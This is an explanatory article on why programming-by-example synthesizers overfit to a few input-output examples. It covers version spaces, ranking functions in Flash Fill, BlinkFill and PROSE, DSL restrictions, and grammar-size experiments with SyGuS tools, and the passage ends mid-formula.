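# Overfitting to examples in inductive program synthesis, and simplicity as a safeguard

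## Why do examples leave the intended program undetermined?

Inductive program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from examples of what they should do. In its most common form, programming by example (PBE), the user specifies the task only through pairs of inputs and their intended outputs. A search procedure called a synthesizer then looks for a program that turns each of these inputs into its output. A program can reproduce every pair and still give wrong outputs for other inputs, a failure researchers call overfitting.

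The term "overfitting" comes from statistics and machine learning, where it usually describes a flexible model that has fitted the noise in a large data set. In programming by example (PBE), the data are a handful of input-output pairs, which are normally correct. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain contrast PBE with machine learning, noting that a PBE system learns from very few examples and that its small scripts must work with perfect precision on any new valid input. Overfitting arises in PBE because the pairs are too few to determine which program the user intended.

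More than one program can fit the same examples. Flash Fill, a programming-by-example (PBE) feature in Excel since the 2013 version, completes a column from what the user has typed at the top of it. On Microsoft's help page, column A holds first names and column B last names. When the user types one full name in column C and starts on the next, Excel previews the rest. Office Watch's *Excel Flash Fill Magic* (2026) tries this on a list in which some people have middle names. Flash Fill leaves the middle names out, but when the user goes back and adds one by hand, Excel adds them to the other cells too. A typed example without a middle name fits both a program that joins first and last names and one that joins all the names.

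### The version space

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind Flash Fill. The synthesizer searches for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose grammar fixes which operations exist and how they combine, rather than in a general language such as Python. A program in this DSL builds its output by joining pieces of text, each of which can be a constant string, a substring of the input, or the result of a loop over such operations. The program finds each end of a substring either by counting characters or by matching a pattern, such as "just before the first run of digits". A conditional at the top level can test the input for patterns and build the output differently for each format.

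A program *p* is consistent if *p*(*x*) = *y* for every example (*x*, *y*) the user supplied. The version space is the set of all consistent programs in the DSL. The target program is the one the user intends, and the examples are the synthesizer's only information about it. If the DSL can express the target and the examples contain no typos, the version space contains the target along with every other program in the DSL that fits the examples.

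The set of programs consistent with the examples is usually enormous. Ellis and Gulwani (2017), in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, put its size at around 10^100 distinct programs in realistic cases. The set is so large because the choices within a program multiply. To extract "706" from "425-706-7709", a program can take the second number, the second-to-last alphanumeric token, or the text between the first and last hyphens, and Gulwani lists further ways. The output may also be built from several pieces, each with its own derivation. A four-character output can be divided into consecutive pieces in eight ways, and each extra character doubles the number of divisions.

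Solar-Lezama separates two problems in synthesis from examples: finding a program that matches the examples, and knowing that it is the program the user wanted. He illustrates this with the single example factorial(6) = 720. A program that multiplies its input by 120 also matches this example, but for input 7 it returns 840 instead of the correct factorial, 5,040.

### Extracting a year

*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, by Ellis and Gulwani, opens with a user who wants to extract the year from each string in a column of untidy bibliographic data. The user gives one example, from "Missing page numbers, 1993" to "1993". Wanting to give only one is realistic, since the paper reports that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. The paper suggests four things the user might have meant and prints two more rows of the column. Running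 the four candidates on those rows gives the following results.

| Candidate program | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 |
| Take the last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 |
| Take the first number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | no output |
| Always print "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| *What the user wants* | *1993* | *1995* | *1992* |

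All four are consistent with the example, but none is right on both of the other rows. If the user adds the middle row as a second example, it rules out "first number" and the constant, but "last number" and "number after a comma" remain in the version space. The final row rules out those two as well, but the target is still not the only program left. Gulwani's DSL can also express a program that takes the last number if the string contains a comma and the first number otherwise. This program is right on all three rows, and it would return 27 on a fourth row reading "1992, 1-27".

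Whether any of this counts as a mistake depends on the rest of the column. Gulwani and Jain use the same task but print only the two rows that contain a comma, and "take the last number" gives the right output for both. A synthesizer therefore overfits when it returns a program that is consistent with the examples but differs from the target on other inputs the user cares about.

Those inputs are often a short list. Gulwani describes an exchange on an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from longer strings. An expert proposed taking the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, which worked on the examples the user had posted but failed on a row without a bracket. The expert then proposed finding the first hyphen and taking 3 characters to its left and 8 to its right. That failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, from which it extracts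 "EDA-MARY 100". Searching for any text of the shape ???-???-???? satisfied the user. A program that requires digits in those positions is different, but may well produce the same outputs on every row the user has. Gulwani concludes that a synthesizer only needs to narrow the version space until the remaining programs produce the same outputs on the inputs in the spreadsheet. A human expert wrote both of the failed programs, which suggests that the problem lies more in the examples than in the search software.

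### Memorizing programs and spurious rules

The constant "1993" and "take the first number" both fail on the middle row of the table, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

The constant is a memorizing program, which stores the example output and computes nothing. With several examples, a memorizing program needs more storage, such as a table with one entry per example or a conditional with one branch for each. Part of Gulwani's algorithm sorts examples into branches. He observes that giving every example its own branch always produces a fit but "would not lead to any generalization", so his algorithm also tries to keep the number of branches small.

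"Take the first number" is a spurious rule. It computes its output from the input and applies a general pattern to the column, but the wrong one. It is right for some cells, such as "1992 (1-27)", so a user who glances at a few may well miss the error. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to count page hits for links in a directory called "pictures". In his examples, the output was the hit count for those links and 0 for all others. The synthesizer found a program that counted slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". It worked because the picture links, and only those, had six slashes in Zorn's data. The spurious rule did no harm here because it agreed with the target on every input that mattered, but a link to a deeply nested file in another directory would have broken it.

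Preferring short programs, the usual advice against overfitting, can also lead a synthesizer to the wrong program. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* points out that, in the year example, extracting the first number takes a shorter program than extracting the year. A synthesizer that returns the shortest consistent program will therefore choose the spurious rule over the intended one. The preference works better against programs that memorize the examples, since these grow with each new example while a general rule stays the same length. But with only one example, the memorizing program is a single constant, and few programs are shorter. This may partly explain why, in an experiment by Gulwani and Jain, choosing the program with the fewest operators after one example gave a correct program for only 2.4% of the test tasks, against 14.2% for a random choice.

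A bias against constants can itself produce a spurious rule, though it seems a natural fix for overfitting. Ellis and Gulwani tried PROSE, the Microsoft library that grew out of Flash Fill, on a column of professors' first names, with one example that put "Dr." in front of "Rebecca". The intended program adds "Dr." as a constant. PROSE penalised constants and favoured programs that extract the beginning of the input, so it took the "r" of "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca" and turned the next name into "Do. Oliver".

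### What has to come from outside the examples

Running a program on the supplied examples cannot expose either failure. By definition, every program in the version space passes that test, including the target, the constant and the first-number rule. Gulwani proves that his algorithm is sound, but this means only that every program it returns gives the right output on each example. Test suites have the same limit. The survey *Automatic Programming* (2024) traces overfitting in both program synthesis and automatic program repair to incomplete specifications, which include test suites.

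In a general-purpose language, consistency with a finite set of examples does not constrain a program's output on any other input. For any such input and any output, there is a consistent program that looks its input up in a table of the examples, returns the stored output if it finds one, and otherwise returns the chosen output. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) starts from the same observation, that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples and give different outputs on other inputs.

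Holding back some of the examples for testing, as machine learning does with validation data, can rule out some unintended programs. A synthesizer could work from the top row of the year table and test the result on the middle row. This would reject the constant and the first-number rule, but not "take the last number". The held-back row helps only because the search did not use it. It is in effect a further example, and a user who has typed only one pair has none to hold back.

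Bayes' rule shows where help could come from. Write *X* for the example inputs and *Y* for their outputs. The probability that the user intends program *p*, given the examples, is

P(*p* | *X*, *Y*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*X* | *p*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *p*).

P(*p*) is the program's probability before any examples arrive. P(*X* | *p*) is the probability that a user who wanted *p* would have picked these inputs. If the user makes no mistakes, the last factor is 1 when *p* is consistent and 0 when it is not. The outputs therefore don't affect the comparison between two consistent programs, which depends only on the other two factors. There are four ways to shift this comparison.

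One way to choose among the programs that fit the examples is to use a prior, P(*p*), that gives some programs higher probability than others. A preference for short programs is one such prior, and so is a ranking function trained on past tasks. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* takes its prior from a language model.

A smaller language assigns P(*p*) = 0 to every program *p* it cannot express. Solar-Lezama defines a DSL for lists with ten constructs, including sorting, joining and recursion, and gives one example, which turns the list of numbers from 1 to 8 into the list from 8 to 1. Infinitely many programs in a general-purpose language could match this example, but the shortest match in his DSL is the correct program for reversing a list.

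Adding examples affects the last factor, since each new example can change it from 1 to 0. But providing them takes effort, and it is hard for the user to know when to stop. *SynGuar* (2021) describes a text-splitting task on which a synthesizer still overfits after nine examples. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a 2025 review, calls ambiguity the main obstacle in programming by example and lists the same remedies, with the system getting the extra examples by asking the user questions.

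The remaining possibility is an assumption about how the examples were chosen, which enters through P(*X* | *p*). *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) builds one into its training tasks by drawing inputs from a distribution that depends on the program and favours inputs relevant to its logic. If real users choose inputs this way, the inputs themselves are evidence about the target program. The forum exchange gives some reason to doubt that they do. The user began with several examples that all had the same format, and Gulwani concluded that a synthesizer cannot count on representative inputs in the first round.

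## How does a ranking function choose among consistent programs?

A ranking function scores every program, and the synthesizer returns the consistent program with the highest score. The score plays the role of the prior P(*p*) in Bayes' rule, because all the consistent programs reproduce the examples equally well. A single example can leave more than 10^20 consistent programs, too many to list and score one by one, so Flash Fill and its relatives store the version space in a compressed form and search it for the best program.

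### Storing more than 10^20 programs

Researchers call this compressed form a version-space algebra. In *BlinkFill*, Singh (2016) traces the idea to Mitchell's work in machine learning. BlinkFill is a spreadsheet tool much like Flash Fill and saves space in the same two ways.

One way the synthesizer saves storage is by listing the possible arguments of an operation separately. To copy part of the input, a program needs one rule for finding the left end and another for the right, and any correct left rule works with any correct right rule. In "Mumbai, India", for example, a rule can find the left end of "India" as the end of the first comma and space or as the start of the second alphabetic word. Singh counts more than 1,000 rules for each end, which makes more than a million ways to copy the word. The synthesizer stores only the two lists and treats every pairing as included, so storage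 grows with the sum of their lengths while the number of programs grows with the product.

Gulwani's algorithm also groups patterns inside a rule when they match the same text. In "425-706-7709", "run of digits" and "run of letters or digits" match the same three stretches of text, so the algorithm stores them as one set and doesn't choose between them until another example distinguishes them.

The other saving applies to programs that join several pieces. For an output of *n* characters, the synthesizer builds a graph with a node for each position from 0 to *n* and an edge from each position to every later one. The edge from *i* to *j* holds all the expressions that can produce the characters between those positions. These are a constant, various ways of copying the characters from the input, and sometimes a loop. Any path from node 0 to node *n*, with one expression chosen on each edge,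 is a program that prints the whole output. There are 2^(*n*−1) paths but only *n*(*n*+1)/2 edges, because different paths share edges.

The number of programs in such a graph follows from a short recursion. Write *w*(*i*, *j*) for the number of expressions on an edge and *N*(*j*) for the number of ways to produce the first *j* characters. Then *N*(0) = 1 and

*N*(*j*) = Σ *N*(*i*) × *w*(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* < *j*.

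Suppose for simplicity that every edge carries ten expressions. A three-character output has six edges and so 60 stored expressions, and *N* takes the values 1, 10, 110 and 1,210. A 20-character output has 210 edges and 2,100 stored expressions, which represent about 6 × 10^20 programs. In real graphs, the number of expressions per edge varies widely. Many edges carry only a constant, and a few carry thousands of expressions.

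A second example produces a second graph, and the synthesizer intersects the two. Each node of the new graph is a pair of positions, one in each output, and each edge keeps only the expressions that appear on both of the original edges. Take a user who wants to put "Mr." in front of names and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The first graph contains a memorizing program, the constant "Mr. Roger". If the user then types "Mr. Simon" next to "Simon", that constant disappears, since the second graph has "Mr. Simon" in its place. So does every expression that copied the "r" of "Mr." from the name, because "Simon" has no "r". The graph that remains holds all the joined-up programs that fit both examples. (Programs with conditionals need an additional step that sorts the examples into branches.)

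### Finding the best program without listing the others

The graph also makes the search for the top-ranked program cheap. Suppose a program's score is the sum of the scores of its pieces. The best way to produce the first *j* characters must then consist of the best way to produce the first *i* characters, for some earlier position *i*, followed by the best expression on the edge from *i* to *j*:

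best(*j*) = max over *i* < *j* of [best(*i*) + score(*i*, *j*)], with best(0) = 0.

The synthesizer works through the nodes from left to right and looks at each edge once. In the 20-character illustration, it compares 210 edges instead of 6 × 10^20 programs. This is dynamic programming, and it closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest path.

The method works only for scores that meet two conditions, which Singh and Gulwani set out in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (2015). The score of a longer program must be computable from the score of the shorter one and a number for the new piece, and a better beginning must never lead to a worse total. The number of pieces meets both conditions, as do the sum, product, maximum and minimum of the edge scores.

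Singh's edge scores for BlinkFill are particularly simple. A constant of length *k* scores 0.1*k*², and a piece of the same length copied from the input scores 1.5*k*². Squaring the length favours long pieces, so copying "Roger" in one go scores 37.5, while copying it letter by letter scores 7.5.

### Two tasks that size cannot separate

Singh and Gulwani use the "Mr. Roger" task to show how hard it is to choose these scores. The "M" has to be a constant, since "Roger" contains no "m". The "r" could be a constant, a copy of the last letter of "Roger", or a copy of the first letter in lower case. Flash Fill finds more than 1,000 ways to copy the "r" and more than 10,000 ways to copy "Roger", so more than 10^7 programs are consistent with this one example. Every program that copies the "r" is wrong, because it can produce a different letter for another name. For example, a program that lowercases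 the first letter would turn the next name on the list, "Simon", into "Ms. Simon".

In the second task, a user wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser". Here the program should copy the "M" from the input, because the next row is "Louis Johnson". The table below compares the right program for each task with a plausible wrong one. The scores are hand calculations from BlinkFill's published weights.

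| Task | Program | Pieces | BlinkFill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roger" → "Mr. Roger" | Right: constant "Mr. ", copied "Roger" | 2 | 39.1 |
| | Wrong: constant "M", copied "r", constant ". ", copied "Roger" | 4 | 39.5 |
| "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser" | Right: copied "M", constant ".", copied "Sipser" | 3 | 55.6 |
| | Wrong: constant "M.", copied "Sipser" | 2 | 54.4 |

Choosing the program with the fewest pieces gives the right answer for Roger and the wrong one for Sipser. Ranking by BlinkFill's weights does the reverse, by a narrow margin each time. The length of the disputed letter doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it is one character out of nine in one output and one out of eight in the other.

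People solve both tasks easily because they know what spreadsheet users tend to want. Singh and Gulwani look for clues that reflect some of this knowledge. The "r" in "Mr." stands between two constant characters, which suggests that it is a constant too. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is a capital letter that keeps its case, and taking the first capital letter of a name is a common operation.

A third task asks for the city in "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". Both "the third alphabetic word" and "the text between the first and second commas" give "Cambridge", but on a row with Los Angeles the first rule returns "Los". A ranking function can favor the second rule because it uses the same delimiter at both ends.

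### Learning the scores from past tasks

Singh and Gulwani turn such clues into numerical features and learn a weight for each, separately for the three levels of the data structure. For the two ends of a copied substring, the features include how common and how long each pattern is. For a single piece of the output, they include whether it is a constant, whether its case changes, its length relative to the input and output, and whether its neighbours are constants. For a whole concatenation, the features are the number of pieces and the combined edge scores, a choice that keeps the dynamic programming valid.

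The ranker learns its weights from examples of correct and incorrect programs, which are labelled automatically. Each training task comes with several input-output pairs. A program counts as correct if it is consistent with all of them, and as incorrect if it is consistent with one pair but fails another. A spurious rule that fits every pair of a training task would therefore be labelled correct, and the ranker would learn to favour it.

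The training objective differs from the usual one in web search, where a good ranking puts all the relevant pages above the irrelevant ones. A synthesizer returns one program, and any correct program will give the user the right outputs. It therefore doesn't matter if a thousand correct programs score badly, as long as one of them comes first. With *f* as the score, the loss on one example is

sign(max *f*(incorrect programs) − max *f*(correct programs)).

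The loss is +1 if an incorrect program ranks first and −1 if a correct one does. It is computed with a sign function, which jumps, and a maximum, which can bend abruptly. This makes them unsuitable for gradient descent, so training uses smooth approximations of both. Training runs from 1,000 random starting points because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

The learned ranking was tested on 175 tasks from the Excel product team and from help forums, with five examples for each task. It was compared with a hand-made ranking in the spirit of Occam's razor, which favours programs with few pieces and simple patterns. The learned ranking needed 1.48 examples per task on average, and the hand-made one needed 4.17. In one random split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking found a correct program from a single example in 91 tasks (74%), while the hand-made ranking did so in none. The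 average may understate how many examples the hand-made ranking needs, because on 72 of the 123 tasks it failed even with all five.

The score was zero out of 123 probably because, after one example, the memorizing program is still a single constant. In *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*, Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues (2019) also tried ranking by shortness, but they discarded these constants first. They got a correct program from one example in 37% of 640 test tasks. The tasks and software differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that memorizing programs caused many of the failures.

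In its remaining failures, the shortness ranking picks a spurious rule. If a user changes "[CCC-0001" to "[CCC-0001]", the shortest program adds a closing bracket to every input, including codes that already have one. Preferring programs with few constants leads to the same mistake.

Natarajan and colleagues trained their ranker on 100 tasks and compared it with several simple rules on the other 640. The table gives the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct.

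| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewest and shortest constants | 38% | 60% |
| Both of these preferences | 44% | 72% |
| Learned ranker (best at first place) | 67% | 83% |
| Microsoft's hand-tuned ranker | 72% | 85% |

The hand-tuned ranker had an advantage because its developers had adjusted it on all the tasks, including the test tasks, over two expert-years of work. The table also shows how much a second example helps, since random weights with two examples do almost as well as the learned ranker does with one.

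This ranker works during the search. PROSE splits a task such as "New York" → "NY" into producing "N" and producing "Y", and keeps only the few top-ranked programs for each. It can't recover the right subprogram after discarding it, so the ranker must score fragments as well as finished programs. Natarajan and colleagues define a program's score as a score for its outermost operation plus a weighted sum of the scores of its parts. The weights cannot be negative, so raising a part's score never lowers the score of the whole.

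Training data for fragments is harder to get because a fragment can't be tested on the user's task. Instead, a fragment counts as correct if it occurs in at least one correct program. Each new ranker also changes which programs the search finds, so training repeats for six rounds in total, each with newly generated programs.

A preference for small programs is more useful once the user's intention is clear. To produce short Python code, Gulwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Programming by Examples*, first used Flash Fill's ordinary ranker to choose a program, ran that program on a sample of the user's data to get many more examples, and then searched for a small program that agreed with all of them. When they ranked by size from the start, 364 of 701 tasks needed more examples than with the ordinary ranker.

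In one task, the user wants the second date in strings such as "06/08/2010 and 08/05/2010". A shorter program extracts the characters at fixed positions, which works if every row has this layout. Flash Fill's longer program looks for a date pattern, so it would also work on a sentence with the dates in other places.

### Scoring what a program does

All these rankers score a program by how it is written. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani argue that this is sometimes not enough. Their main example is the program that took the "r" of "Dr." from "Rebecca" and so turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". PROSE ranked it first because its ranking favors programs that avoid constants and copy the beginning of the input, which are usually sensible preferences. Ellis and Gulwani then tried a ranking of program structures learned from data, and it made the same mistake.

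The program's execution trace, the record of what it does when it runs, shows that it is probably wrong. The program reads the first letter of "Rebecca" to make the "r", then reads that letter again as part of the whole name. People rarely want a program to use the same bit of text twice. The ranker therefore uses three facts about each run: whether the copied substrings overlap, whether any of them repeats, and whether they lie next to each other. Overlap is a strong sign of a wrong program, repetition is a weaker one, and adjacency is a weak sign of a right one.

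The overlap feature also distinguishes the two tasks on which the size rules failed. The wrong program for "Mr. Roger" copies the "r" and then all of "Roger", which overlap, while the right program for "M.Sipser" copies "M" and "Sipser", which do not. But overlap depends on two pieces that may be far apart in the program, so the synthesizer cannot add it up edge by edge. Ellis and Gulwani therefore have PROSE list up to 1,000 of its best programs, and then rerank them.

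Ranking functions can also use the rest of the column as evidence. A user who has typed one output usually has many more rows to fill in, and the synthesizer can run each candidate program on them. The outputs of the intended program tend to look alike. In a column of billing codes, the program that always adds a bracket returns "[CPT-00350]" and "[CPT-00340]" for two rows but "[CPT-115]]" for another. The extra bracket makes the last output unlike the others, which is evidence against the program.

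To measure this, the authors summarise a program's outputs with what they call a descriptor, *D*. It is a small set of text patterns, such as "[CPT-", then digits, then "]", together with a probability for each string the patterns could produce. Let *Y* be all the outputs, *Y*ₗ the ones the user typed and *Y*ᵤ the ones the program predicts for the other rows. The authors compare two hypotheses. If the program is correct, all of *Y* comes from the intended program. If it is incorrect, only *Y*ₗ does. Leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate, the comparison is

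log P(*Y* | correct) − log P(*Y*ᵤ | incorrect).

They approximate each probability by the probability of the descriptor times the probability of the outputs given the descriptor. The terms for the predicted outputs then cancel, which leaves

*θ* · *φ*(*D*) + Σ log P(*y* | *D*), summed over the outputs *y* in *Y*ₗ.

The first term scores the descriptor itself using about a dozen features *φ* with learned weights *θ*. For instance, descriptors with fewer patterns score higher, and those that produce empty outputs score lower. The second term is high when the outputs the user typed are typical of the whole column. The patterns can include categories such as personal names. Given the single example "Brenda Everroad" → "Brenda", PROSE turned "Judith K. Smith" into "Judith K.", while the new system returned "Judith".

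The final model combines the features of the code, the trace and the outputs. It adds up the probabilities of all listed programs that give the same outputs and returns the most probable set of outputs, so several less probable programs that agree can outweigh a single more probable one. It was tested on 447 string tasks and 488 tasks of extracting tables from text. The table shows the share of tasks on which every predicted output was right, with ten-fold cross-validation for the unseen tasks.

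| Features | Strings: training | Strings: unseen | Text: training | Text: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 13.7% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE, tuned by hand on these tasks | 76.4% | – | 65.8% | – |
| Execution trace | 56.6% | 46.1% | – | – |
| Outputs | 68.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 68.2% |
| Program structure | 77.9% | 57.9% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| All combined | 88.4% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 69.2% |

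On unseen string tasks, a ranker that uses features of program structure drops 20 percentage points, while one that uses features of the program's output drops less than 2. The structure-based ranker has itself overfitted in the ordinary statistical sense, because it learned patterns in the training tasks that do not carry over. On unseen text tasks, adding structure features to output features hardly helps.

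These figures assume that a correct program is among PROSE's top 1,000. The researchers gave each task more examples until this was true, although one example was enough for all the text tasks and 91% of the string tasks. Listing 1,000 string programs took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.45 seconds to find only the best one.

Singh's BlinkFill uses the other rows with less computation, by finding the patterns that all the inputs in a column share before the search begins. For the billing codes, the shared pattern is "[CPT-" followed by digits. From one example, BlinkFill learns a program that copies everything up to the end of the digits and adds a bracket, which gives the correct output for every row. On 207 tasks, BlinkFill needed an average of 1.27 examples, against 1.53 for Flash Fill with its learned ranking, but BlinkFill cannot handle tasks that need conditionals or loops.

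Outputs on other rows do little to help a ranking function choose between programs when the right and wrong outputs look equally regular. One task from Natarajan and colleagues rounds "112" to "110" and "117" to "120". A program that always rounds towards zero fits the first pair but returns "110" for "117", which looks as plausible as "120" in a column of multiples of ten. A preference for similar outputs could count against the right program when the user wants an exception, as in another task from the same collection that turns timestamps into months but labels a row of gibberish "Not a date."

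### When users want something the training tasks did not

The rounding example comes from an experiment by Natarajan and colleagues on fitting a ranker to particular users. After ordinary training, their ranker placed rounding towards zero above rounding to the nearest value. This preference was accidental, because both kinds of rounding give the same outputs in many of the training tasks. The researchers copied three tasks that called for rounding to the nearest value ten times each and retrained the ranker. It then ranked rounding to the nearest value first and chose a correct program from the single example "112" → "110".

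They did the same with dates. A user gives an example that turns "23/12/2010" into "2010 23 12" and wants "3/4/2010" to become "2010 3 4". Padded dates were more common in the original ranker's training tasks, so it chose a program that pads the day with a zero and returns "2010 03 4". Copying two training tasks with unpadded dates and retraining the ranker solved the problem.

Both repairs were easy because the researchers knew what the users wanted and had training tasks that showed it. A ranker cannot infer such a preference from the example alone. Two people could type "2010 23 12" next to "23/12/2010" in identical spreadsheets, one wanting padded days and the other not. If the ranker uses only the programs and the spreadsheet, it gives both people the same program, which is wrong for one of them. This is also true of a ranker with far more training data, including one that uses the likelihood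 of the code under a language model. It can learn which format is more common and so be wrong for fewer people, but to be right for both it needs information about the user, such as their country, or the output they want for "3/4/2010".

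## Can the language be restricted so that it cannot express a memorizing program?

A ranking function only moves an unwanted program down the list, but if the DSL cannot express the program, the synthesizer cannot return it for any set of examples. Restricting the DSL looks like a promising way to prevent memorizing programs, because they depend on a few constructs that a language designer could leave out.

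### What a lookup table needs

A program that memorizes several examples usually relies on equality tests on whole inputs, a conditional for each example, and constants for the outputs.

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues) gives two small languages for functions of two integers, *x* and *y*. One, the linear language, has only *x*, *y*, integer constants and addition, so every program in it has the form *ax* + *by* + *c*. A program can memorize one example by returning a constant, but with only three coefficients it usually cannot fit four arbitrary examples. No program in this language can compute the larger of *x* and *y*.

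The conditional language replaces addition with if-then-else, and its conditions use ≤, "and" and "not". It can compute the larger number as "if *y* ≤ *x* then *x* else *y*". It can also memorize any list of examples, because its conditions can test for equality even without an equals sign. For instance, "*x* ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ *x*" is true only when *x* is 3.

If the designer removes the constants from the conditional language, a program can only compare *x* with *y* and return one of them. This leaves four functions: *x*, *y*, the larger and the smaller. None of them is a lookup table, and two examples are enough to identify the function that returns the larger number. But programs in this language can no longer cap a value at 100 or replace negative numbers with 0. Similarly, programs in a string language without constants could not add the "Mr." to "Roger".

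The designer could instead allow constants in outputs but ban them from conditions. A program could then no longer recognize a particular input, but it also couldn't treat a cell reading "N/A" differently from the rest. The designer could also limit the number of conditionals. With *b* conditionals, a program can store at most *b* + 1 constant outputs, so it cannot memorize *b* + 2 examples whose outputs all differ. The limit also excludes any target with more than *b* + 1 cases, which matters for solvers that build programs case by case.

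None of these restrictions does much against spurious rules. "Take the first number" contains no stored output, equality test or conditional.

### The counterexample loop

Alur and colleagues introduced their two languages to illustrate syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. A SyGuS problem consists of a logical formula that specifies what a function *f* must do, a grammar of allowed expressions, and a background theory that fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. The synthesizer must find an expression in the grammar that satisfies the formula for every input. If *f* should return the larger of two numbers, the formula could require that *f*(*x*, *y*) is at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. The specification can also be a list of examples, and the annual SyGuS competition added a track for such problems in 2016, as Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2016) report in *SyGuS-Comp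 2016*.

Many SyGuS tools use a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner starts with no examples and proposes an expression that fits all the examples it has so far. An oracle, often an automatic theorem prover, then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, an input on which the expression fails. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again.

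Suppose a learner tries short expressions first and has to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers. In the conditional language without constants, it might propose *x*, which fails on (0, 1), and then *y*, which fails on (1, 0). The correct output is 1 in both cases, and the maximum is the only function in the language that fits both examples. If the language has constants, the learner's next proposal is the constant 1, which is shorter than any conditional. The oracle rejects it with the input (0, 2). Now "if *x* ≤ 0 then *y* else 1" fits all three examples and is as long as the correct program, so the learner may need another round. The larger language therefore requires more counterexamples for the same target.

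A wrong candidate slows this loop but never reaches the user. In programming by example, there is no specification to check candidates against, so the synthesizer could return the constant 1.

### Five tools and six grammars

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse synthesis tools perform with a larger grammar. They ran five SyGuS tools (CVC4, EUSolver, LoopInvGen, SketchAC and Stoch) on 180 problems, using six grammars for each problem and limiting each run to 30 minutes.

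Every problem asks for a loop invariant, a condition that is true before a loop starts, stays true after each pass, and guarantees the desired result when the loop ends. In one problem, *m* and *n* are integers with 0 ≤ *m* ≤ *n*. The program sets *x* to 0 and *y* to *m*, then adds 1 to *x* until *x* reaches *n*. Whenever the new *x* is greater than *m*, the program also adds 1 to *y*. The task is to prove that *y* equals *n* at the end. LoopInvGen found an invariant with three parts: *n* ≥ *y*; *y* ≥ *x*; and either *m* = *y*, or *x* ≥ *m* and *x* ≥ *y*. When the loop ends, *x* is at least *n*, so the first two parts imply that *y* equals *n*.

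The table shows how LoopInvGen did on this problem with each of the six grammars that Padhi and colleagues used. All six have "and", "or", "not", integer variables and integer constants, and each includes everything in the grammars above it.

| Grammar | What it adds | Time | Counterexample rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | not solved | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | addition, subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
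| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | division, remainder | 68.0 s | 88 |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant with the Peano grammar as with Polyhedra, but needed 31 more rounds. The invariant uses only comparisons, so even the Intervals grammar can express it. With Peano, the earlier candidates included conditions such as 2*y* = *n* and *y*(*m* − 1) = *m*, which have no obvious connection to the loop.

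These are parts of spurious rules. Even the Equalities grammar can express a memorizing program, because "and", "or" and equality with constants are enough to list every state in which the condition should be true. The larger grammars therefore gave the learner more wrong general rules to try, but memorizing was already possible without them.

Across the 180 problems, every tool failed on some that it had solved with a smaller grammar, and the number of these failures grew with the grammar. When Padhi and colleagues added multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems, 18 of which it had solved with the Intervals grammar. Adding multiplication of variables made LoopInvGen fail on 10 such problems.

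A larger grammar can slow a tool down without any overfitting, because there are more expressions to search in each round. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the larger grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. In 67% of these slower runs, the number of rounds was unchanged, which points to the larger search as the cause. The number rose in 27%, which is evidence of overfitting, and fell in 6%. When the number of rounds rose, the run was slower 79% of the time.

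On these figures, overfitting was a real but secondary cause of the slowdown. The loop problem above suggests the same. From Intervals to Peano, the time grew by a factor of about 210 but the number of rounds by a factor of less than 5, so an average round took about 46 times as long. The comparison leaves out failed runs, since nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed, so it gives only indirect evidence about why CVC4 lost its 21 problems.

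### Why more expressive grammars need more examples

Padhi and colleagues also prove that some overfitting is unavoidable once a grammar is expressive enough. They call a problem *m*-learnable by a given learner if, with some oracle, the learner finds a correct program after at most *m* counterexamples. This definition is generous because the oracle may pick the most helpful counterexamples, whereas machine learning theory usually asks a learner to cope with random examples. It is stricter in requiring the program to be exactly right, since machine learning theory usually tolerates a small error.

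Suppose the set of inputs, *X*, and the set of outputs, *Y*, are both finite. A sequence of *i* counterexamples contains *i* different inputs, each with an output. The number of sequences with at most *m* counterexamples is therefore

*T*(*m*) = Σ |*X*|! / (|*X*| − *i*)! × |*Y*|^*i*, summed over *i* from 0 to *m*.

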